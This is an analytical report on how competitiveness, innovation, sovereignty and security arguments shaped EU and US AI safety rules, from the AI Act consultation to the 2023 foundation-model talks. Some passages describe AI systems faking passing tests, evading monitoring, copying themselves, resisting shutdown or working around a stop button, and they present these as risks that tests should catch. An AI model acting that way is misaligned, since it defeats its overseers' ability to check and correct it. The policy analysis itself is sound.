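# How competitiveness arguments shape which AI safety measures seem legitimate

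## What a frame is and how its effect on safety rules can be tested

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with several aims. They want to prevent harm from the systems that firms, hospitals and public offices use, and they worry about larger dangers from the most capable models. They also want AI companies, data centres and jobs on their own territory. In the European Union and the United States, officials often debate safety rules in terms of this economic aim, treating a testing requirement as a question of competitiveness, sovereignty or innovation.

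The vocabulary may change the rules by shaping perceived legitimacy, meaning whether decision-makers see a measure as something government can properly require. Or officials may decide on other grounds and then choose whatever language is current. Nobody can observe legitimacy directly, but the measures officials adopt and the reasons they give are recorded in writing.

Seven episodes between 2018 and December 2026 have left a fairly full record. Four are European: the consultation that preceded the EU AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), the 2023 negotiation over its rules for large models, the drafting of a code of practice for those models, and the later delay and simplification of the Act. Three are American: California's vetoed 2024 safety bill and the law that followed it; the 2025 consultation on a federal AI Action Plan; and the attempt to override state AI laws.

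### Everyday, catastrophic and alignment harms

"AI safety" covers dangers that have little in common. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a warehouse forklift with an AI system that should brake when somebody steps into its path. The system fails to recognise a colleague, the brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. This is an everyday harm, in which a system in ordinary use injures or wrongs particular people. Another example is a hiring tool that rejects good applicants for bad reasons. The AI Act deals with most such cases through its category of high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or border control, or in the safety parts of regulated products.

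Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided weapons or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct a system or switch it off. The nearest term in the AI Act is systemic risk, which means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and firms can build them into many products.

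Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The term describes the cause of a harm, which may be small or large. A misaligned coding assistant might only fake a passing test, while a far more capable one with access to other computers might contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen without misalignment, since an obedient model could help a criminal make a weapon. The distinction matters because officials who accept a duty to guard against weapons may still see no reason for a duty to look for unintended aims.

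### Entman's definition of a frame

To frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The idea comes from communication research, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, proposed this definition to give a loosely used word one meaning. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though not every frame does all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

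What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when American elites argued hard over whether to fight Iraq at once or give sanctions more time. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so critics who wanted it fell outside what Entman calls "acceptable discourse" and had little chance of influencing policy. If competitiveness arguments affect AI safety rules, they may well do so in the same way, with officials disputing how far to lighten a duty while none of them proposes to strengthen it.

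Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that the frame influenced anyone, because audiences bring their own beliefs and some will not adopt it. A count of how often "competitiveness" appears in speeches is therefore weak evidence of its effect, and researchers have turned to lobbying records and survey experiments to measure effects. An argument about competitiveness can be a frame and still be true, since a safety rule can reduce a country's market share.

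### Four frames in official language

The competitiveness frame presents AI policy as a contest for growth, market share or technological lead, and counts regulation as a cost. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), used it in an August 2026 speech to French employers, telling them that AI "is an economic and technological battle" (The National, 2026). She said Europe had the industry, the researchers and the data, and had to turn them into an economic advantage. Her speech contains most of Entman's elements: the problem is unused potential, the cause is the end of cheap energy and open trade, and the remedy is to scale up.

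The innovation frame presents AI policy as the removal of obstacles to new products and young firms. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the emerging AI sector, according to Fortune (2025). Speakers often merge this frame with the competitiveness frame, in which the feared loss is a country falling behind rather than a company or product never coming to exist.

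Under the sovereignty frame, AI policy is about controlling one's own technology and not depending on foreign suppliers. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while reducing dependencies and resisting foreign interference. According to the document, the EU relies on outside providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Its opening pages list interrupted supplies, foreign access to data and a shrinking industrial base as risks, but not misbehaving models. The frame can also justify regulation, such as a law proposed in the same package that would require governments to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud and AI services they use.

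The security frame presents AI policy as defence against hostile states, criminals and weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI "as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

Officials mix these frames and move between them. In 2025 von der Leyen called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". A year later, she argued that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*).

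The competitiveness frame can also favour safety rules. Speaking directly after Vance in Paris, von der Leyen replied that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe". In September 2026 she argued more strongly, in remarks collected in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), that Europe would never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, argues that rules on transparency and accountability give businesses and consumers reason to trust AI, which leads them to adopt it and makes the market grow. She concedes that a reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, goes further and rejects the supposed choice between security and regulation altogether.

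Part of its support comes from a review of two decades of research, which found fairly well-established evidence that stricter environmental regulation leads to more innovation. However, a factory that cuts waste under stricter rules is a loose analogy for an AI developer.

### How a frame could reach the text of a rule

A frame can affect which costs and benefits an official lists for a safety measure, before anyone adds them up. Under the competitiveness frame, compliance spending and delayed releases are listed as costs with figures attached, while an accident that never happens has no figure. Von der Leyen (2026), in her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, put the saving from twelve packages of legal simplification, most of them unrelated to AI, at about €17 billion a year. That figure measures work that firms no longer have to do, but not any protection that may have been lost with it.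 The same accounting has a long history in medicine. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how critics of stricter American drug review after 1962 complained of a "drug lag", which treated the time spent on review as a harm to patients.

A frame can also determine who has the burden of proof. If the product is the presumed danger, its maker has to show that it is safe, but if regulation is the presumed danger, supporters of a rule have to show that the risk is real before government may act. That is hardest for catastrophic risks, because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) limits the center's focus to "demonstrable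 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead puts the burden on the maker, arguing that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith without verifiable evidence.

A frame can also affect which part of government leads. A government that sees AI as an industrial matter tends to put an economy ministry in charge, while one that sees it as a weapon brings in the security services. The lead body writes the first draft, picks the experts and words the consultation questions, and later critics mostly have to work with its text. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department as "industry's primary point of contact" within government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that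 Executive Order 14409, by contrast, gave early tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and the standards institute NIST. Causation can also run the other way, because a ministry that is already in charge will bring its own frame.

A frame limits the reasons officials can give in public. An official who privately fears losing control of AI may argue for a test on cybersecurity grounds because colleagues will accept those. The stated purpose then affects how the rule is applied and whether it lasts, because agencies write guidance to fit that purpose, courts consult it when the wording is unclear, and a later government can cut whatever does not serve it.

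### One testing duty under each frame

Suppose a legislature considers requiring developers to test a model for loss of control and report the results before releasing it. Engineers would place the model in a simulated computer network and watch whether it tries to disable monitoring, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The table shows how the debate might go.

| Frame | What counts as the cost or gain | Who must prove what | Who leads | Reason officials can give |
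|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Weeks lost while rivals release | Supporters: that the danger outweighs the lost lead | Economy or trade ministry | Rivals will not wait |
| Competitiveness, trust version | Buyers' confidence | Developers: that the model passed | Product regulator or standards body | People buy what they trust |
| Sovereignty | Control over foreign models; burden on the few domestic ones | Foreign suppliers: that users keep control | Digital or industry ministry | We must control what we depend on |
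| Innovation | A fixed expense that young firms cannot spread | Regulators: that small developers can comply | Science or enterprise ministry | New firms need room to grow |
| Security | Protection from hijacked or weaponised models | Developers: that enemies cannot misuse the model | Security agencies | Enemies could turn it against us |

Under the competitiveness frame, the natural compromise is to wait until other countries adopt the same duty. Soares and Jahangir report that American officials used this argument in September 2026, when they warned that slowing down could give China an advantage. Under the innovation frame, the natural compromise is to exempt small companies. That makes sense when the concern is paperwork, but less sense when it is loss of control, because that risk depends on what a model can do and hardly at all on its developer's age or size. The sovereignty frame could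 strengthen or weaken the case for the duty, depending on whether the duty falls mainly on foreign suppliers or on a domestic developer that the government hopes to protect.

The security frame is the most likely of the four to save the test, but it may change what the test measures. An agency that looks for enemies will ask whether a criminal could use the model to break into a power station. Testing whether the model would do something nobody asked for requires a different experiment. The Commerce Department's examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of control.

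The trust version supports the duty as long as customers care about the result. Car buyers can compare crash ratings, and a bad rating reduces sales. But a firm that buys an AI model to answer customers' emails has little reason to pay extra to reduce a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The trust version is therefore better suited to everyday harms, which buyers can see and suffer from, than to catastrophic ones.

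### How the EU and the United States make rules

In the EU, the Commission drafts almost all legislation. It usually first holds a consultation, which officially invites the public and organisations to comment on a policy, and publishes an assessment of the expected costs and benefits. The draft then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each settles its own position, which the Parliament does through specialised committees. The two then negotiate the final text with the Commission in a closed meeting called a trilogue, and both must approve the result. The sovereignty package of June 2026 was at the start of this process when EUbusiness reported that its legislative proposals would go to Parliament and Council for negotiation. After a law is adopted, the Commission can add detail through delegated acts,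 which are secondary rules that the law authorises it to make, and European standards bodies write the technical specifications that companies follow to show compliance. However, Ståhl and Romani stress that a standard cannot create a protection that the legislation does not guarantee. People can therefore introduce frames early, through consultation replies, or late, in a trilogue that leaves few public records.

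A US federal law needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Many bills never get out of committee. Where Congress has given an agency the power to regulate, the agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and must respond to the important ones. A request for information (RFI) is less formal. The agency asks for views before it has proposed anything and doesn't have to respond to them. Presidents also issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies but cannot by themselves create new duties for private companies. A later president can revoke these orders.

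States make laws in much the same way, with a governor in place of the president, and their legislative committees hear witnesses in public. New York and California have passed laws regulating the most advanced models. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject that overrides them. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from around June 2026 that would have temporarily preempted certain state AI laws.

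### An outcome scale and three tests

Officials can do one of four things with each measure: keep it, keep it but give it a different purpose, weaken or delay it, or drop it. The unit of analysis is the single duty, because officials can keep a reporting rule and drop a testing rule in the same law. The baseline is the version of that duty in the earlier official text. A mandatory duty that becomes voluntary counts as weakened.

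Some cases are hard to classify. When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the government went on evaluating advanced models through voluntary agreements with developers. A statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* called this the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation", and noted that Lutnick promised both to hold systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. Both readings fit "kept under a different purpose", though someone concerned mainly with alignment risk might reasonably call the measure weakened. Delays are also hard to classify, because a postponed duty may return intact, or the extra months may give its opponents another chance. The EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, were accompanied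 by talk of burden reduction and competitiveness, yet Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had mostly gained time. The EU's plan for a separate AI liability directive is easier to classify as dropped, because the Commission shelved it.

Linking an outcome to a frame takes three tests. The first is whether the frame came before the change. Because somebody is always talking about competitiveness, this test needs a particular speech, letter or submission with a date on it. The second is whether officials adopted the frame in the official text or in the reasons they gave for it. The third is whether the form of the change matches the frame. An exemption for start-ups matches the innovation frame far better than a general delay, which would suit almost any opponent of the rule.

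The remaining test is whether other causes explain the change equally well. The most obvious is lobbying access, since a company may get its way because it can reach the minister. Technical standards may be missing, so that firms have no agreed way to comply. A duty may be legally unworkable, perhaps because its key term is too vague to enforce or it clashes with another law. Or party control may have changed, and the new majority would have cut the measure regardless of the arguments. This last cause is hard to rule out for the creation of CAISI, which followed a change of president. Access is harder to separate from framing, because lobbyists use frames when they make their case.

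The tests can be applied to Executive Order 14409. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". The version of 2 June contains no mandatory licensing and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On the scale, the measure counts as weakened. The timing is consistent with an effect of the competitiveness frame, since Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew the earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness. Uptake is also consistent with an effect, at least for the related innovation frame, because the final order pairs innovation with security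 in its title and relies on voluntary cooperation.

But Mitchell also reports that the delay followed calls to Trump from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The callers' argument may have persuaded him, or it may have mattered more who was calling. The public record supports either account, so at most part of the delay can be attributed to the frame. Outsiders could not even check uptake at first for the testing arrangements that came out of the order. The White House finalised them in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the text had not been released.

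## The EU's 2020 consultation on AI and the 2021 draft law

The EU's work on an AI law began in June 2018, when the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and to advise governments on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that this advice was to cover Europe's competitiveness as well as regulation. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed several of the group's members, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM and three from lobbying associations. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

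### The passage on longer-term concerns

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and invited comments. Most of the draft dealt with harms that already existed or soon might, such as identifying people without their consent. The group also named three possible longer-term developments in one short passage: machines with subjective experience, machines that act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system not limited to one domain) that improves itself without supervision. It wrote that the chance of such developments might be very low from the perspective of 2018, but the harm could be very high, so somebody should invest in reducing the uncertainty.

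A footnote outlined the alignment problem. An AGI that builds a more powerful successor, which then builds another, might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that its successors will have the same goals.

The members could not agree on any of this, and said so in a note above the passage. Over 500 people and organisations submitted public comments in six weeks, and Smuha calls the concerns about AGI and artificial moral agents "the most blatant example" of a subject on which these comments contradicted each other.

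The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept a shortened version of the section. It still mentions unknown dangers and calls for regular assessments of them, but it no longer proposes investing in the question or explains how alignment might fail. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely.

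Their interviews are more useful for explaining why the passage shrank. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had argued for the passage, conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Haggstrom (2019), who was outside the group, describes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* how he worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines towards the end, "albeit unsuccessfully as regards what actually ended up in the final version".

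Industry features much more in accounts of the group's "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to draw them up. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated facial identification and AI systems that operate in disguise. A leaked early draft still contained red lines, according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, but in the version published in December the group wrote of "critical concerns". Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019,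 Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

Business lobbying is therefore a good explanation for the lost red lines, although the evidence comes mostly from people who had wanted to keep them. It does little to explain the cuts to the longer-term passage, which imposed no duty and would have cost companies nothing. A simpler explanation for those cuts is that many of the experts did not believe in the danger. Competitiveness may have contributed a little, since it is awkward to discuss machines that escape human control in a document meant to win users' confidence, but Klöver and Fanta do not report anyone giving that reason.

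### Trust as a selling point

The group had tied ethics to trade from the start. Its draft called an ethical approach "key to enable responsible competitiveness", because ethics would create trust and trust would spread the use of AI. Metzinger later put the reasoning more bluntly in an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, though nobody wanted to admit it. If people could not trust American and Chinese products on ethical grounds, trustworthy AI might be the selling point that put Europe back in the lead. The Commission gave a similar aim when it welcomed the guidelines in April 2019, which cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a think-tank brief, summarises as making the EU a global leader in trustworthy AI.

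In February 2020 the Commission turned this idea into a plan for legislation. Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a document setting out options before any law exists, had two halves. The "ecosystem of excellence" covered investment, research centres, skills and help for small firms. The "ecosystem of trust" covered regulation, mainly binding requirements for high-risk uses that companies would have to meet before putting a system on the market. The Commission linked the two halves by claiming that a lack of trust was one of the main things holding back AI in Europe.

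This is almost purely the trust version of the competitiveness frame, and it gave the Commission an economic reason to propose binding duties after offering only voluntary guidelines. The White Paper's examples were everyday ones that suit this frame, such as a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road.

Two ethicists from the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, were nonetheless disappointed. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they praised the plan to assess systems before sale but criticised the simple division into high-risk and low-risk uses. They thought the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

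### Who answered and what the Commission asked

The consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew just over 1,200 contributions. According to the breakdown the Commission published with its 2021 proposal, 406 came from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society (including trade unions), 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

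In two blocks of the questionnaire, respondents rated items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The first block listed six concerns: that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, take actions nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The second listed six possible legal requirements, including the quality of training data and human oversight.

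None of these twelve items mentioned catastrophe, loss of control or unintended aims. Someone worried about those risks and someone worried about a forklift that fails to brake could both give "AI may endanger safety" a 5, and the results would not distinguish them. The item on unexplained actions comes closer to alignment, though a system can be inexplicable and harmless. Respondents could raise catastrophic risk in open-ended answers and position papers, but no closed question measured how many people shared the worry. This omission is a milder version of the one Entman noticed in the Gulf War debate.

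The written comments show the camps more clearly than the ratings do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even when it is not at fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), a Brussels NGO, wrote that compliance "must be evaluated by a trusted external actor". The French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation dwelt "more on concerns than on opportunities" and asked for examples of benefits, to "further foster societal acceptance".

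Thales's wording closely resembles the Commission's. Both wanted the public to accept AI and treated acceptance as something policy should produce. But the Commission expected rules to reassure people, while Thales seems to have feared that talk of danger would put them off. It is unclear from the shared vocabulary who borrowed from whom, because company employees and Commission officials had spent nine months in the same expert group.

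Metzinger suspected companies of prolonging the ethical debate to postpone legislation, which he called "ethics washing". In his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he dismisses "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only people can be trustworthy, but he also calls the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. If delay was the aim, it lasted about two years. The Commission then proposed a binding law and justified it partly in the language of trust.

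### How far companies differed from everyone else

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed the ratings in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They excluded 460 replies that did not identify the kind of respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. That left 505 organisations: 201 businesses and business associations, 109 NGOs, 85 academic institutions and 110 others, mostly public authorities and trade unions. For each organisation, they averaged the six concern ratings into one score and the six requirement ratings into another, which they took to measure how strict a law the respondent wanted. They compared the groups using linear regression.

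Scores were generally high, averaging 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for strictness. Businesses scored 0.47 points lower than academic institutions on concern and 0.36 points lower on strictness, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The predicted strictness score was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs, so the typical company in the sample still rated binding requirements as important. The type of organisation explained less than a fifth of the variation in either score, so there was also a lot of disagreement within each group.

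The gap between businesses and academics also varied by question. Businesses rated the concern that AI may endanger safety only 0.24 points lower than academics did, but they rated the concern about actions nobody can explain 0.60 points lower. This was the largest gap between the two groups on any concern, and it was on the concern most closely related to alignment.

Tallberg and colleagues tested whether national competitiveness mattered using the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which scores countries on measures such as the number of AI companies and start-up funding. Their coefficients imply that businesses would be 0.30 points less concerned than other organisations in a country scoring zero, and 0.90 points less concerned in a country scoring ten. The gap widens because businesses become less concerned as the score rises, while other organisations become slightly more concerned.

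Tallberg and colleagues conclude that a stronger AI sector widens the divide between businesses and other respondents on both concern and strictness. Their regression supports this for concern at the usual 5 percent level. The estimate for strictness is about the same size but slightly too uncertain to meet that threshold. Assigning Brussels lobby groups to Belgium, which supplied 129 of the 505 replies, also seems odd, though the main difference between businesses and others remains without them. The pattern could mean that firms worry less about AI where they stand to gain more from it, or that firms in countries with stronger AI sectors know the technology better.

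The study measures what organisations wanted, not whether they got it. It also assumes that the main conflict in AI policy is between innovation and protection. That fairly describes how the Commission, the Council and the Parliament talked at the time, but the assumption means the data cannot show whether respondents would have divided differently over a question about losing control of AI.

### From the questionnaire to the April 2021 proposal

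The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal's stated "twin objective" was to promote the uptake of AI and address its risks. It supported innovation through measures such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under an authority's supervision. Its core was a list of duties for high-risk systems.

Several of the expert group's red lines returned in the 2021 draft of a binding law, after industry got the words "red lines" removed from the group's voluntary document. The Commission proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The draft did not cover military AI.

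One explanation for what survives such a process is that officials keep whatever they can write as a workable legal duty, no matter who asked for it. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) tests this idea on 326 of the consultation's position papers. Lake wrote keyword rules that assign sentences to themes such as fundamental rights or innovation, and sorted the papers into six clusters by their mix of themes. Lake also applied the rules to the White Paper and the final Act of 2024 to measure how closely each cluster resembled each text.

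According to Lake, the cluster concerned with standards, oversight and technical governance lost the least resemblance between the two texts, the industry and innovation clusters lost the most, and the rights cluster was in between. Since firms and business associations made up roughly 70 percent of the industry cluster, this would count against explaining the result simply by lobbying power. Drafters cannot make European prosperity a legal requirement the way they can with keeping logs.

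The argument is attractive, but the measurements behind it are weak. The theme that grew most was governance and regulation, and one of its trigger words is "regulation". The AI Act is legally a regulation and refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout, so the theme would have grown whatever lawmakers had decided. The text and the caption of the chart comparing the clusters also give opposite interpretations of the chart's numbers. Lake puts the share of sentences coded at about nine percent in one place, but an appendix implies about half. Lake acknowledges that resemblance does not show cause. The thesis also never analyses the 2021 draft. Lake used the Act, which followed three years of negotiation over the draft.

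The questionnaire allows a cruder but more direct comparison. The table shows the average importance that academic institutions and businesses gave each requirement, and what the Commission then proposed for high-risk systems. The averages are calculated from the coefficients of Tallberg and colleagues.

| Requirement in the questionnaire | Academic institutions | Businesses | April 2021 proposal |
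|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | 4.58 | 4.12 | Binding duty |
| Keeping records and data | 4.42 | 4.11 | Binding duty |
| Information on purpose and nature | 4.49 | 4.26 | Binding duty |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4.52 | 4.25 | Binding duty |
| Human oversight | 4.60 | 4.05 | Binding duty |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 4.67 | 4.36 | Safety duties; liability left to other laws |

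Businesses liked human oversight least of all the requirements and differed most from academics on it, but the Commission kept it. The only item the Commission partly left out was liability, which businesses rated highest. Business reluctance therefore does not predict what happened to these duties. The workable-duty explanation fits better, but this case is a weak test of it, because the Commission chose all six items itself before anybody replied, and items chosen by the drafters tend to survive a consultation.

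PICUM's demand for assessment by an outside body is a harder test. Such assessment is workable, and the EU already required it for many medical devices, but the Commission adopted it for only a small part of its list of high-risk systems. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring or education would check their own compliance. The Commission justified this by saying that the AI sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to build up.

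Allowing self-assessment counts as a weakening on the outcome scale, because the White Paper had outlined a larger role for independent testing. It is also the clearest sign in the draft that the innovation frame had an influence. The frame had already appeared in the submissions, the Commission used it in its reasons, and self-assessment is the sort of relief one would expect from it. However, the shortage of auditors could also explain the choice, and the Commission mentioned the two reasons together.

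### General-purpose systems and catastrophic risk in the draft

The Commission sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", the use for which a provider offers them. This works for a tool that ranks job applicants but works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. The draft's duties would fall on whoever turned such a model into a hiring tool, and the model's original developer would often have none. The draft contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, which were disputed only later in the negotiations.

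Timing explains part of this. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3, an early large language model that could handle many unrelated tasks, on 11 June 2020, three days before the consultation closed. The Commission published its proposal ten months later, so it had time to react. But it had modelled the law on EU product safety rules, which are written for products with a known use, and its questionnaire had produced no figures suggesting that anyone wanted a different approach.

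The 2021 draft had no separate category for catastrophic risk. Its closest provisions concerned infrastructure and accidents. AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity counted as high-risk, and providers had to report serious incidents, including deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The human overseer of a high-risk system had to be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means. This would help if the system malfunctioned, but the draft did not specifically require anyone to test whether a system might work around the button, which was roughly the concern raised in the footnote that the expert group had cut two years earlier.

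None of this counts as a loss on the outcome scale, because no earlier official text had proposed a duty on catastrophic or alignment risk. The expert group had named the danger in its original passage but gave no test, threshold or responsible party that a drafter could have copied. The Commission reserved the power to add high-risk uses, but only within the eight areas already on its list, such as employment, policing and border control. A model that was dangerous because of its general abilities would not have fitted any of them.

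## The 2023 negotiation over foundation models in the EU AI Act

The Commission's draft had left a gap on general-purpose models, which negotiators mostly called foundation models, a term Stanford University researchers had coined. The gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because people were using the chatbot for whatever they liked. By late 2023, a dispute over how to fill the gap was endangering the whole law.

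In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of the planned duties on foundation models with codes of conduct, so that Europe could build AI companies of its own. Two weeks before the deal, they seemed to be winning. The final Act regulates most models lightly, as they wanted, but it also imposes binding duties on systemic risk for the most capable models.

### Five versions of the text

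Work on the gap started before ChatGPT. In May 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed regulating foundation models regardless of their use, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. The national governments adopted a more cautious position in December 2022. Some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide later how to adapt them. The governments exempted small and medium-sized firms and developers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use.

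Parliament started out stricter. In March 2023, the two members leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

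By June Parliament had dropped the idea and written a separate Article 28b for foundation models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to involve independent experts in evaluating the model and register it in a public database. The article listed "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the model, among the qualities developers had to achieve, which was the closest EU legislators had come to an alignment duty.

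The trilogue began that month. By October negotiators were discussing tiers, with the strictest duties for "very capable" models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". Developers of these models would face regular outside vetting and independent audits. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes a tiered approach as already agreed by then. With their November paper, the three governments were therefore trying to reopen the question.

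The table compares the duties that each version placed on developers of the models themselves.

| Duty | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | None | High-risk rules, to be adapted later | All foundation models | None | Models with systemic risk |
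| Test the model | None | High-risk rules, to be adapted later | All foundation models, with independent experts | Describe testing in a "model card" | Models with systemic risk |
| Document the model | None | High-risk rules, to be adapted later | All foundation models | Model card for every model | All models, except some open ones |
| Summarise training data | None | None | Generative models, copyrighted material only | None | All models |
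| Penalties | None | Fines | Fines | None at first | Fines |

### What the companies argued

OpenAI's early lobbying did not appeal to Europe's place in the world. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses records released by the Commission to show that three OpenAI employees met officials in June 2022. The employees were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In a paper that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and the amendment does not appear in Parliament's June 2023 text. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

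An official who knew of the June meeting remembered the message as a fear that "overregulation" could affect innovation. This innovation frame suits an American company in Brussels better than an appeal to European sovereignty would. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models. The same month, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then took it back.

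The sovereignty argument came from European businesses. Two weeks after Parliament's vote, executives published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that the draft would jeopardise "Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Reuters' *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023) reported more than 160 signatories. The signatories predicted that compliance costs and liability would drive innovative companies abroad and make investors withdraw, leaving Europe less productive than the United States. They wrote that countries with the most powerful language models would have "a decisive competitive advantage".

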